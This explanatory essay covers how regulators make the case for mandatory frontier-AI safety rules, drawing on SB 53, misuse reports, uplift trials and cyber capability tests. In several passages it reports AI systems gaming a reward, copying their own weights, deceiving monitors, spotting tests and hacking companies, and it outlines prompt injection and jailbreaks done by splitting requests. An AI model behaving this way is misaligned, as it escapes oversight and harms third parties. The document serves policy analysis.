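# How regulators make the case for mandatory AI safety protocols: unintended harm and malicious use

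## The kinds of harm that AI safety rules answer

Mandatory AI safety protocols legally require companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to test them for dangerous abilities, put safeguards in place, document how they do both, and report serious failures to a public authority. California enacted such a law in September 2025. The European Union has comparable duties in its AI Act, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal ones. Legislators defend these rules on the grounds that people may use advanced AI to do harm deliberately and that AI may do harm nobody intended. Whether either ground justifies a rule depends on the evidence, the cost and what other law already covers. But regulators must first sort the harms, because the measures that stop a criminal are mostly different from those that stop a faulty product.

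### What the law requires, and of whom

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California law Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that the developer adds to the original run. The amount of computation is a proxy for capability. Capability is hard to know before a model exists, but a company planning a training run knows roughly how much computation it will use.

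A safety protocol is a documented set of tests, safeguards and procedures by which a developer assesses and reduces the risk from its models. SB 53 calls this document a "frontier AI framework". Earlier drafts used the term "safety and security protocols", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the risks from models that it runs only inside the company, and the security of unreleased model weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The developer decides what its framework will contain on all ten subjects, since the act sets no particular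 standard.

"Mandatory" means that the law requires the protocol and backs the requirement with a penalty or an order. Many developers had protocols before any law required them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. But a company can withdraw a voluntary protocol. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

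The act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is a frontier model using deception to get around the developer's own monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. Deception is the only one of the four types of critical safety incident that a developer must report even if no harm has happened yet.

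A large developer that fails to report faces the civil penalty. Smaller frontier developers must file the same report, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so their duty is mandatory in a weaker sense. The act encourages developers of models below the frontier threshold to report, but does not require it.

### Malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects

AI harms are usually sorted into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These come from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. California relied on the January 2025 edition. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a hearing that May, presented the categories to legislators. Bengio and colleagues keep them in the current edition.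 The term "systemic risks" can cause confusion because in EU law "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, whatever its cause. "Systemic effects" is a safer term for harm that arises from many people and institutions relying on AI at once.

In malicious use, a person intends the harm and uses the model to cause it. Fraudsters clone the voice of an executive or a relative to persuade the victim to transfer money. Criminal groups and groups with ties to governments use models to write code for hacking tools. Legislators worry most about an untrained person getting expert help towards a biological weapon. In each case, the model may work exactly as its developer built it, and the only difference from legitimate use is who is using it. This makes prevention difficult, because training the model to refuse, filtering requests and vetting users also get in the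 way of honest customers. Others can intervene later. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders. The developer has much less control if it releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can then remove the safeguards and work where nobody monitors them.

A malfunction causes harm that nobody intended. Most malfunctions are far more ordinary than the escape from human control that discussion of frontier AI tends to focus on. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's hearing paper describes two ordinary failures. In 2022 the city of Toronto used a predictive tool to decide when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer advertised 90 percent accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never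 overrode the tool. A system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, went into hundreds of American hospitals in 2017 after doing well in internal tests. An outside study in 2021 found that it missed two thirds of cases and produced a high rate of false alarms.

The same paper describes a hospital that trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to find out which of them were in most danger. One of the most accurate models recommended sending asthmatics home. Asthmatics with pneumonia do die less often than other patients, but this is because hospitals know the combination is dangerous and automatically give them more care. Another system, used in American healthcare, gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients who were equally at risk, in line with a history of lower spending on Black patients' treatment.

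Different people could have prevented these failures. The hospital's own testing exposed the pneumonia model's error. Toronto's officials could have overruled their tool. The sepsis system's weakness became known only when outsiders checked the developer's figures. All four systems are narrow tools that predict one thing from past data, not frontier models, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover them. California legislators considered such tools in a separate bill. The Toronto case is good evidence that AI can fail unnoticed while people trust it, but it does little to support a rule about frontier models.

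General-purpose models also fail in ordinary ways. Bengio and colleagues cite legal briefs with invented precedents and an invented discount fare for bereaved passengers. Other failures occur because the developer specified the goal badly. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game. He wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points. Without malfunctioning, the system learned to drive in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because replenishing power-ups there were worth more points than winning.

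Loss of control is the extreme form of malfunction, and experts define it differently. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Both list the same three conditions for loss of control: a goal at odds with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that provides the opportunity. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capability. In September the panel, which the UN General Assembly established and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, found that all three conditions had come together that summer, when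 AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped the incident, so whether it counts as loss of control depends on the definition used.

Preventing this sort of harm is mainly the job of the developer and whoever decides what the system is allowed to access. Bengio and colleagues point to the importance of the surrounding infrastructure, the system's access to the outside world and its permission to act. A customer-service chatbot with a misguided goal can do less damage than an agent with unrestricted access to a data centre.

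Systemic harm comes from the combined choices of many users, each of whom may get what he or she wanted. No one person is to blame, and often nothing has malfunctioned. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writers on one online labour platform were earning 5.2 percent less a month, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. In another study, doctors who had worked with AI assistance for three months became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee adds that if hospitals and banks all depend on the same few models, one defect would affect all of them at once. A single developer can do little about lost earnings or skills, but governments can retrain workers, and hospitals can make doctors practise unaided.

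The harms included in each category have changed between editions of the International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition listed bias under malfunctions, and privacy, copyright and environmental damage under systemic risks. The 2026 edition omits all four because its scope is narrower, covering only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. The omission does not imply that these harms matter less.

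California's legislators narrowed the range of harms further in SB 53. They found, according to AGORA's copy of the act, that advanced AI systems could have capabilities "that pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The finding omits the third category, systemic effects, although the committee's hearing paper had discussed them under the heading of catastrophic risk. The operative part of the act matches the finding, since it counts only harm from a single incident, which excludes a slow fall in writers' earnings. A decent reason for the omission is that a safety protocol examines one company's models, and no test of one model would reveal what happens to a profession when millions of people use it.

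The finding is also cautiously worded. It states that "there is concern" about such risks if developers proceed without diligence and reasonable precaution, not that the risks are probable. A neighbouring finding explains why the rules are mandatory. The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### Cases that cross the lines

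Bengio and colleagues concede that their categories can overlap and do not cover every harm. When a case fits two categories, it is more useful for a regulator to ask who could have stopped the harm than who intended it.

Stolen model weights are the clearest example. The thief has bad intentions, as perhaps do the people who receive the model, but the theft succeeds only through a security failure that the developer did not intend. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a mild version. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms. Meta could not apply later safeguards to those copies. Harm that follows a theft counts as malicious use, but the remedy is ordinary corporate security, so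 SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The reporting duty is narrower. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose a frontier model to a foreign intelligence service and not have to report the theft to California under that heading until someone was hurt.

A model might also copy its own weights to an outside server, which would be a malfunction rather than a theft. In at least one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied what it had been led to treat as its own weights to a new server when it had the opportunity. The act covers "exfiltration" of the weights regardless of who or what carries it out, and the same security measures would help against both theft and malfunction.

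A careless user intends no harm but contributes to it. The lawyer who files a brief full of invented precedents could have looked them up, and Toronto's officials could have tested the water. Psychologists call this habit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when correction took extra effort. Such cases start with a malfunction, and the error causes damage when the user acts on it. Developers can lower the error rate and warn about the errors that remain, but the user or the user's employer can often check the output most easily, which weakens the case for placing the whole duty on the developer. If the habit spreads across a profession, the problem gradually becomes systemic, and no particular user's carelessness explains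 it.

Sometimes an attacker causes the malfunction. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the page or email follows them as though they came from its user. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that reads a harmless-looking message and sends the user's private data to a stranger. The attack works because the model fails to tell one person's instructions from another's. Police may pursue the attacker, but the attack will keep working until better engineering corrects that failure.

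The hardest case is an agent that breaks the law while pursuing a legitimate goal. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision. A user might ask for something lawful, and the agent's quickest way to do it might be to break into somebody else's computer. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. The user doesn't have one, and a court would struggle to find one in software. SB 53 avoids the need to establish what the model intended. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

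This case is no longer hypothetical. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. If nobody wanted the break-in, it is a malfunction. If a user had told the agent to get the result by any means necessary, carelessness would also be involved, and if a user had sent the agent specifically to distance themselves from the crime, it would be malicious use. The three would look identical from outside, and the developer may never learn which one occurred, but limiting the agent's access and monitoring its actions would reduce the danger in all of them.

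### The early case for regulating the developer

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made an influential early argument that these harms call for law, and in particular for law aimed at developers. The group included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wrote about severe risks to public safety from "misuse or accident", so the argument included both malicious use and unintended harm from the start. They defined frontier models by what the models could do, and suggested computing power only as an initial way to identify them. Their case rests on three problems.

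Dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, appeared quite suddenly in several language models. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disputed this suddenness at the time, but the argument does not really depend on it. A foundation model can still surprise people because it can attempt more tasks than anyone can test. Capabilities can also grow after release, when users find better ways of prompting a model or connect it to tools such as search engines. Failures can surface late too. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

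A model in wide use is also hard to control. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get past the refusals. Whether a request is harmful may also depend on facts the developer cannot see. For example, a propagandist might ask for much the same persuasive text as a company writing to its staff.

Finally, AI capabilities spread through open release, theft and imitation. Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 had an openly available equivalent about two years after its announcement, while LLaMA took a week to spread. In 2023 an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one.

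These problems compound one another. A developer may release a model without knowing of a dangerous capability, find that its safeguards do not cover it, and be unable to recall the copies. Regulators traditionally govern a technology by its use, through rules for sectors such as hospitals or power companies. Those rules would miss the danger because criminals and hostile governments do not seek a sector regulator's approval. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight has to begin during development and continue after release. They proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

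Later events have supported parts of this argument. In 2023 its proponents admitted that the models then in use did not appear to have the dangerous capabilities that concerned them. Two years later, as Bengio and colleagues recount, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes the first problem worse, since even a test designed to find a capability may now miss it. Anderljung and colleagues established where a rule would have to act if there is to be one, but their case for compulsion is weaker. They thought that self-regulation "seems likely to be insufficient", a forecast about company behaviour that had little record behind it in 2023. They also warned against overregulation and conceded that their definition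 of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law.

From there, a regulator works in a rough order. It first names the harm and establishes who, if anyone, intends it, how it comes about and who could prevent it. It then gathers evidence that the harm happens or could happen, and estimates how likely and severe it is and how much AI adds to what people could already do without it. The regulator considers compulsion only where voluntary practice and existing law would not deal with the harm. It then weighs the benefits of a rule against its costs, allowing for what is still unknown. Finally, it writes the legal definition and the threshold, and chooses a duty that would prevent the harm.

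## Gathering evidence of malicious use

Once a regulator has named a malicious harm, it needs to find out whether people already cause it with AI, or soon could. Recorded cases show that somebody has tried. Trials measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not. Capability tests show what a model can do by itself under conditions the tester chose, sometimes before any criminal can get hold of it. These three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. A high test score does not mean that attacks will follow, and misuse may be common even when few cases are recorded.

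### Recorded cases

Much of the detailed public record of malicious use comes from developers, because they can read what their users typed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers without permission to train a rival model.

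One espionage group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it when it was detected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In another intrusion, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

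Misuse extends beyond hacking to surveillance. In Mali, one subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform ran on locally installed models and kept working.

Cases like these show that people use commercial models for serious wrongdoing, and give some idea of who those people are and where the safeguards failed. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but its safeguards were less reliable when the hacker split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Detail like this is more useful than any count of cases to a regulator deciding what a safety protocol should cover.

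The cases cannot show how common misuse is, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical. They are also weak evidence of how much difference the model made. Anthropic's investigators judge this by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but they cannot rerun the attack without Claude. Their conclusion that AI has removed most of the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals is an informed judgement based on reading the logs, without a comparison group. The difficulty of measuring Claude's contribution is most obvious in the conventional weapons cases, where the users already had the expertise and the hardware. Claude might have been decisive there, or it might have saved some competent engineers a few weeks.

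### What a count of cases misses

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of AI, found in 67.3 percent of the accounts, was writing malware and other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

Both numbers cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught. If the company detects half of all misusers' accounts, its 832 bans imply a total of 1,664. If it detects one in ten, the total is 8,320. Anthropic cannot work out the share it detects from its own records, because they don't show which accounts it missed.

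The share also varies with the kind of user. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. An automated tool probably recognises malicious code more easily than a polite email that is part of a fraud, so malware writers may make up too much of the 832. People who ask for malware outright are also more likely to be counted than people who spread the request over twenty sessions. The published case studies have the opposite bias because Anthropic picks the striking ones, so they might lead a reader to picture spies where the ban statistics might suggest clumsy amateurs.

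Trends have the same problem, because bans go up when a company improves its detection, even if crime does not. A low count is also ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their stronger safeguards. That may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if a few careful users had evaded detection.

Developers also cannot see all misuse. OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse of their own models, but each company sees only its own customers, and nobody monitors an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their networks, sees attacks from the victims' side. Its statements in autumn 2026 show how far the record can lag behind events. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*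 (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still the case in early November. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that it said had begun in September.

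This can happen without anyone being careless, because victims take time to notice an intrusion and investigators take longer to establish that AI was involved. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software, which criminals combine with cheap open models or with access they buy from illegal resellers. Neither route would show up reliably in a developer's ban statistics. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also said current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but later ones may be stealthier. If so, the number of recorded attacks could fall even as the actual number rises.

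Everyday misuse, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, is the hardest to count. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and a service that creates false identities. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put deepfakes among the harms that had already had real effects by May 2025, and called widespread harm by malicious actors less established. Official fraud statistics usually start with a victim's complaint, and the victim of a telephone scam may have no idea whether the voice was synthetic. A rise in total losses therefore doesn't show how much of it is due to AI. A sexual deepfake is itself evidence of misuse, but many victims never learn that it exists and some who do would rather not report it, so police and charity figures are best read as a minimum.

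### Trials that measure uplift

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task when they use a model. Measuring it requires a comparison group that has the same resources except the model. Those resources normally include the internet, because a model adds little if it only repeats what a search engine would find.

The best-known early exercise took place in 2023, when students in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour testing whether chatbots could help untrained people obtain a pandemic pathogen. They got round the safeguards, and the chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave written guidance. Two years later, the committee in California still presented this to legislators as evidence that AI could lower the barriers to biological weapons. The exercise showed that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject, but nobody compared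 the students with people who had only a search engine or tested whether a novice could act on the advice.

Later studies are much better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology questions and coding problems on a computer, some with language models and the others with ordinary internet access. After statistical adjustment, the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, appears to be an odds ratio, because accuracy itself was only about 3.5 times as high. The effect is large by either measure. It is also large on one virology test, where novices with models scored 0.277 on average, against 0.051 for those without.

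The advantage from AI assistance shrank in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier public studies had mostly tested planning on paper, and the few with hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using a harmless one from gene therapy research. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so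 the trial came closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what the public could get from them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure, so the models made no detectable difference. Some secondary results were more favourable to the models. At growing cells, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher success rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect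 and a substantial benefit.

Several factors may explain why the models' large advantage on written tests nearly disappeared in the lab. Experts write the questions in biology tests, using technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task, and people with models requested the right materials no more often than people without them. Much of the skill is also physical, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think that the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

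The result does not prove that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, an effect that security officials would care about. The trial also did not include trained scientists, who can recognise a bad answer and might gain more. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

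The age of the models also matters, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and the strongest models of December 2026 are several generations newer. Better models use wrong sequences and wrong reagents less often. Cyber testing gives an idea of how fast a result can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the length would grow roughly tenfold in the sixteen months after the laboratory trial.

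Biology may not move at that pace, and a better chatbot still cannot do the physical lab work. A new trial might again find no effect, but the old one cannot settle the matter. If an older model gave novices real help, a newer one with the same safeguards probably would too, whereas a null result for the older model leaves open whether the newer one would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Laboratory trials are also slow. Theirs ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, so developers had released newer models before legislators could read them.

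### Tests of what a model can do

Capability tests are faster, and the most striking results come from cybersecurity, where testers can build a target and see whether a model gets in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find. AISI gave each model only the goal of taking control of the research systems.

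OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median was 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not observed in its earlier networks. The first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network, was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI recorded 3 successes in its 10 attempts.

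A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would win twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve straight wins probably reflect a higher rate on this network. The larger uncertainty is whether the network resembles the ones people actually use, and more runs would not reduce it.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the test conditions, several of which favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same service. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI security staff to respond to alarms. AISI had disabled one of the Windows security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest fixes. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was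 small and had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

AISI notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' results. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is only a test of capability.

The absence of defenders is probably the biggest difference from a real attack. The NCSC found that current AI-driven attacks make a lot of noise, and one that needs 15 hours gives a competent security team time to notice it and shut it out. A real attacker also needs a reason to choose the target and a way to profit from it, and may fear arrest. At $168 an attempt, however, an attacker can afford to fail often. Somebody prepared to spend a few thousand dollars would still break into a network that stops nineteen attempts in twenty, provided that the attempts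 are independent and the defenders do not learn from earlier ones.

Testing by the security company Irregular gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

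The two sets of results relate to different parts of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second condition, and AISI believes its results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Irregular's challenges are closer to a test of the first condition, for which the evidence is weaker.

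Capability tests may also give a regulator some warning. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models on AISI's cyber tests by six to ten months, and the gap later narrowed. If that pattern continued, a dangerous capability found in a closed model would be available for anyone to download within a year. AISI cautions that the earlier pattern does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

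In biology nobody can run the equivalent of Zero Energy, because a complete test would mean making a weapon. Testers rely on written exams and harmless substitutes instead. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that leading models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but their own trial is the reason to be careful with such scores. A chemical example in the California committee's paper calls for similar caution. In 2022 researchers adapted a drug-design system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 candidates within six hours. These were only computer designs, and they came from a narrow tool, not a frontier model.

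### Cyber, biological and everyday misuse compared

| | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Everyday misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Many, some very large; the NCSC reports a marked rise since September 2026 | Attempts that Anthropic detected and stopped | Plentiful, but with no reliable total for AI's part |
| Uplift trials | AISI's test did not measure help to human attackers | Large effect on computer tasks; no significant effect on the main laboratory measure with mid-2025 models | Hardly needed to show that the harm occurs |
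| Capability tests | Strong: success in every completed run on AISI's hardest network, without defenders | Strong on written tests, which overstate practical help to novices | Less important, since cheap and older tools are enough |
| Size of harm | Large thefts and disruption; potentially critical services | Potentially mass casualties | Usually one victim at a time, but very many victims |

Cyber misuse has the best evidence overall, since criminals are known to be using AI and the newest models have been shown to be more capable than those in most recorded cases. There is still no documented attack by a model of Astra's class on a well-defended organisation whose staff were fighting back. (Models have broken into real companies by accident, but those intrusions are evidence of malfunction.) For now, the harm consists mostly of familiar crimes committed faster and in greater volume. NCSC's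 *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The agency also found that ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, which matters when a regulator asks whether developers or their potential victims should carry the duty. NCSC took a more urgent tone after the Zero Energy result, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk has changed for every organisation.

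The evidence that everyday misuse causes harm is overwhelming, but it gives little support to a rule specifically about frontier models. Fraudsters can clone a voice without the most capable model, and people can make sexual deepfakes with an image tool that runs on a home computer. This evidence could justify strong laws against the conduct itself, or duties for banks and websites.

Biological misuse has the least recorded evidence of any kind of misuse and the largest possible harm. The recorded cases are attempts, such as the biological research listed in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). An attempt shows that someone was interested, but it is little evidence of whether they would have succeeded. Requiring the kind of record that exists for cybercrime would mean waiting for attacks, so regulators have to rely on tests and trials.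 The developers that added biological safeguards in 2025 were acting on this kind of evidence.

Researchers could feasibly gather some of the missing evidence. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more participants would show whether the null result still holds. For cyber misuse, the obvious next experiment is to have human attackers, some with a model and some without, attack a network that a security team is actively defending. Either experiment would also help with the separate estimate of how much AI adds to what criminals could do without it.

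## Gathering evidence of unintended harm

A model can malfunction without anyone knowing, whereas misuse is known at least to the person responsible. The evidence of a malfunction may be among millions of test records that no employee has read, and the victim may have seen nothing unusual. A regulator can look for unintended harm in public incident databases, lawsuits, developers' disclosures, outside reviews of those developers, and laboratory tests of model behavior. In 2026, the most alarming facts came from the developers, often months after the event.

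### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Most are links to news stories, and editors group the stories about one event into a single incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. The OECD calls an event an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm.

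Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The total includes deepfakes and fraud as well as malfunctions, so a regulator studying unintended harm would have to separate them first. Even then, more reports would not necessarily mean more harm, and nobody records how often AI systems work properly. Incident databases are most useful for their breadth, since they include failures in hospitals, police forces and cars that no frontier developer would report. But they rely on news coverage, so they miss most of what happens inside AI companies.

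### Harm to people who use chatbots

Some of the most serious recorded harm has happened to ordinary users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the product had made him dependent on it and responded badly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle this and several similar cases, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

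Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. According to their complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures could be accurate. In the month the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is a kind of malfunction.

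Lawsuits can uncover evidence that companies are unlikely to volunteer, because a court can order a defendant to hand over its records. But they are slow, and they depend on a family finding the conversations and a lawyer. The complaint also includes only what one side selected from a long exchange. It is very hard to establish what a chatbot contributed to a suicide when the person may also have been ill, lonely or under other pressures.

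In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate measures how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, and some of them may well be better off for it. Finding out how many are worse off would require comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots, which can't be done through a lawsuit.

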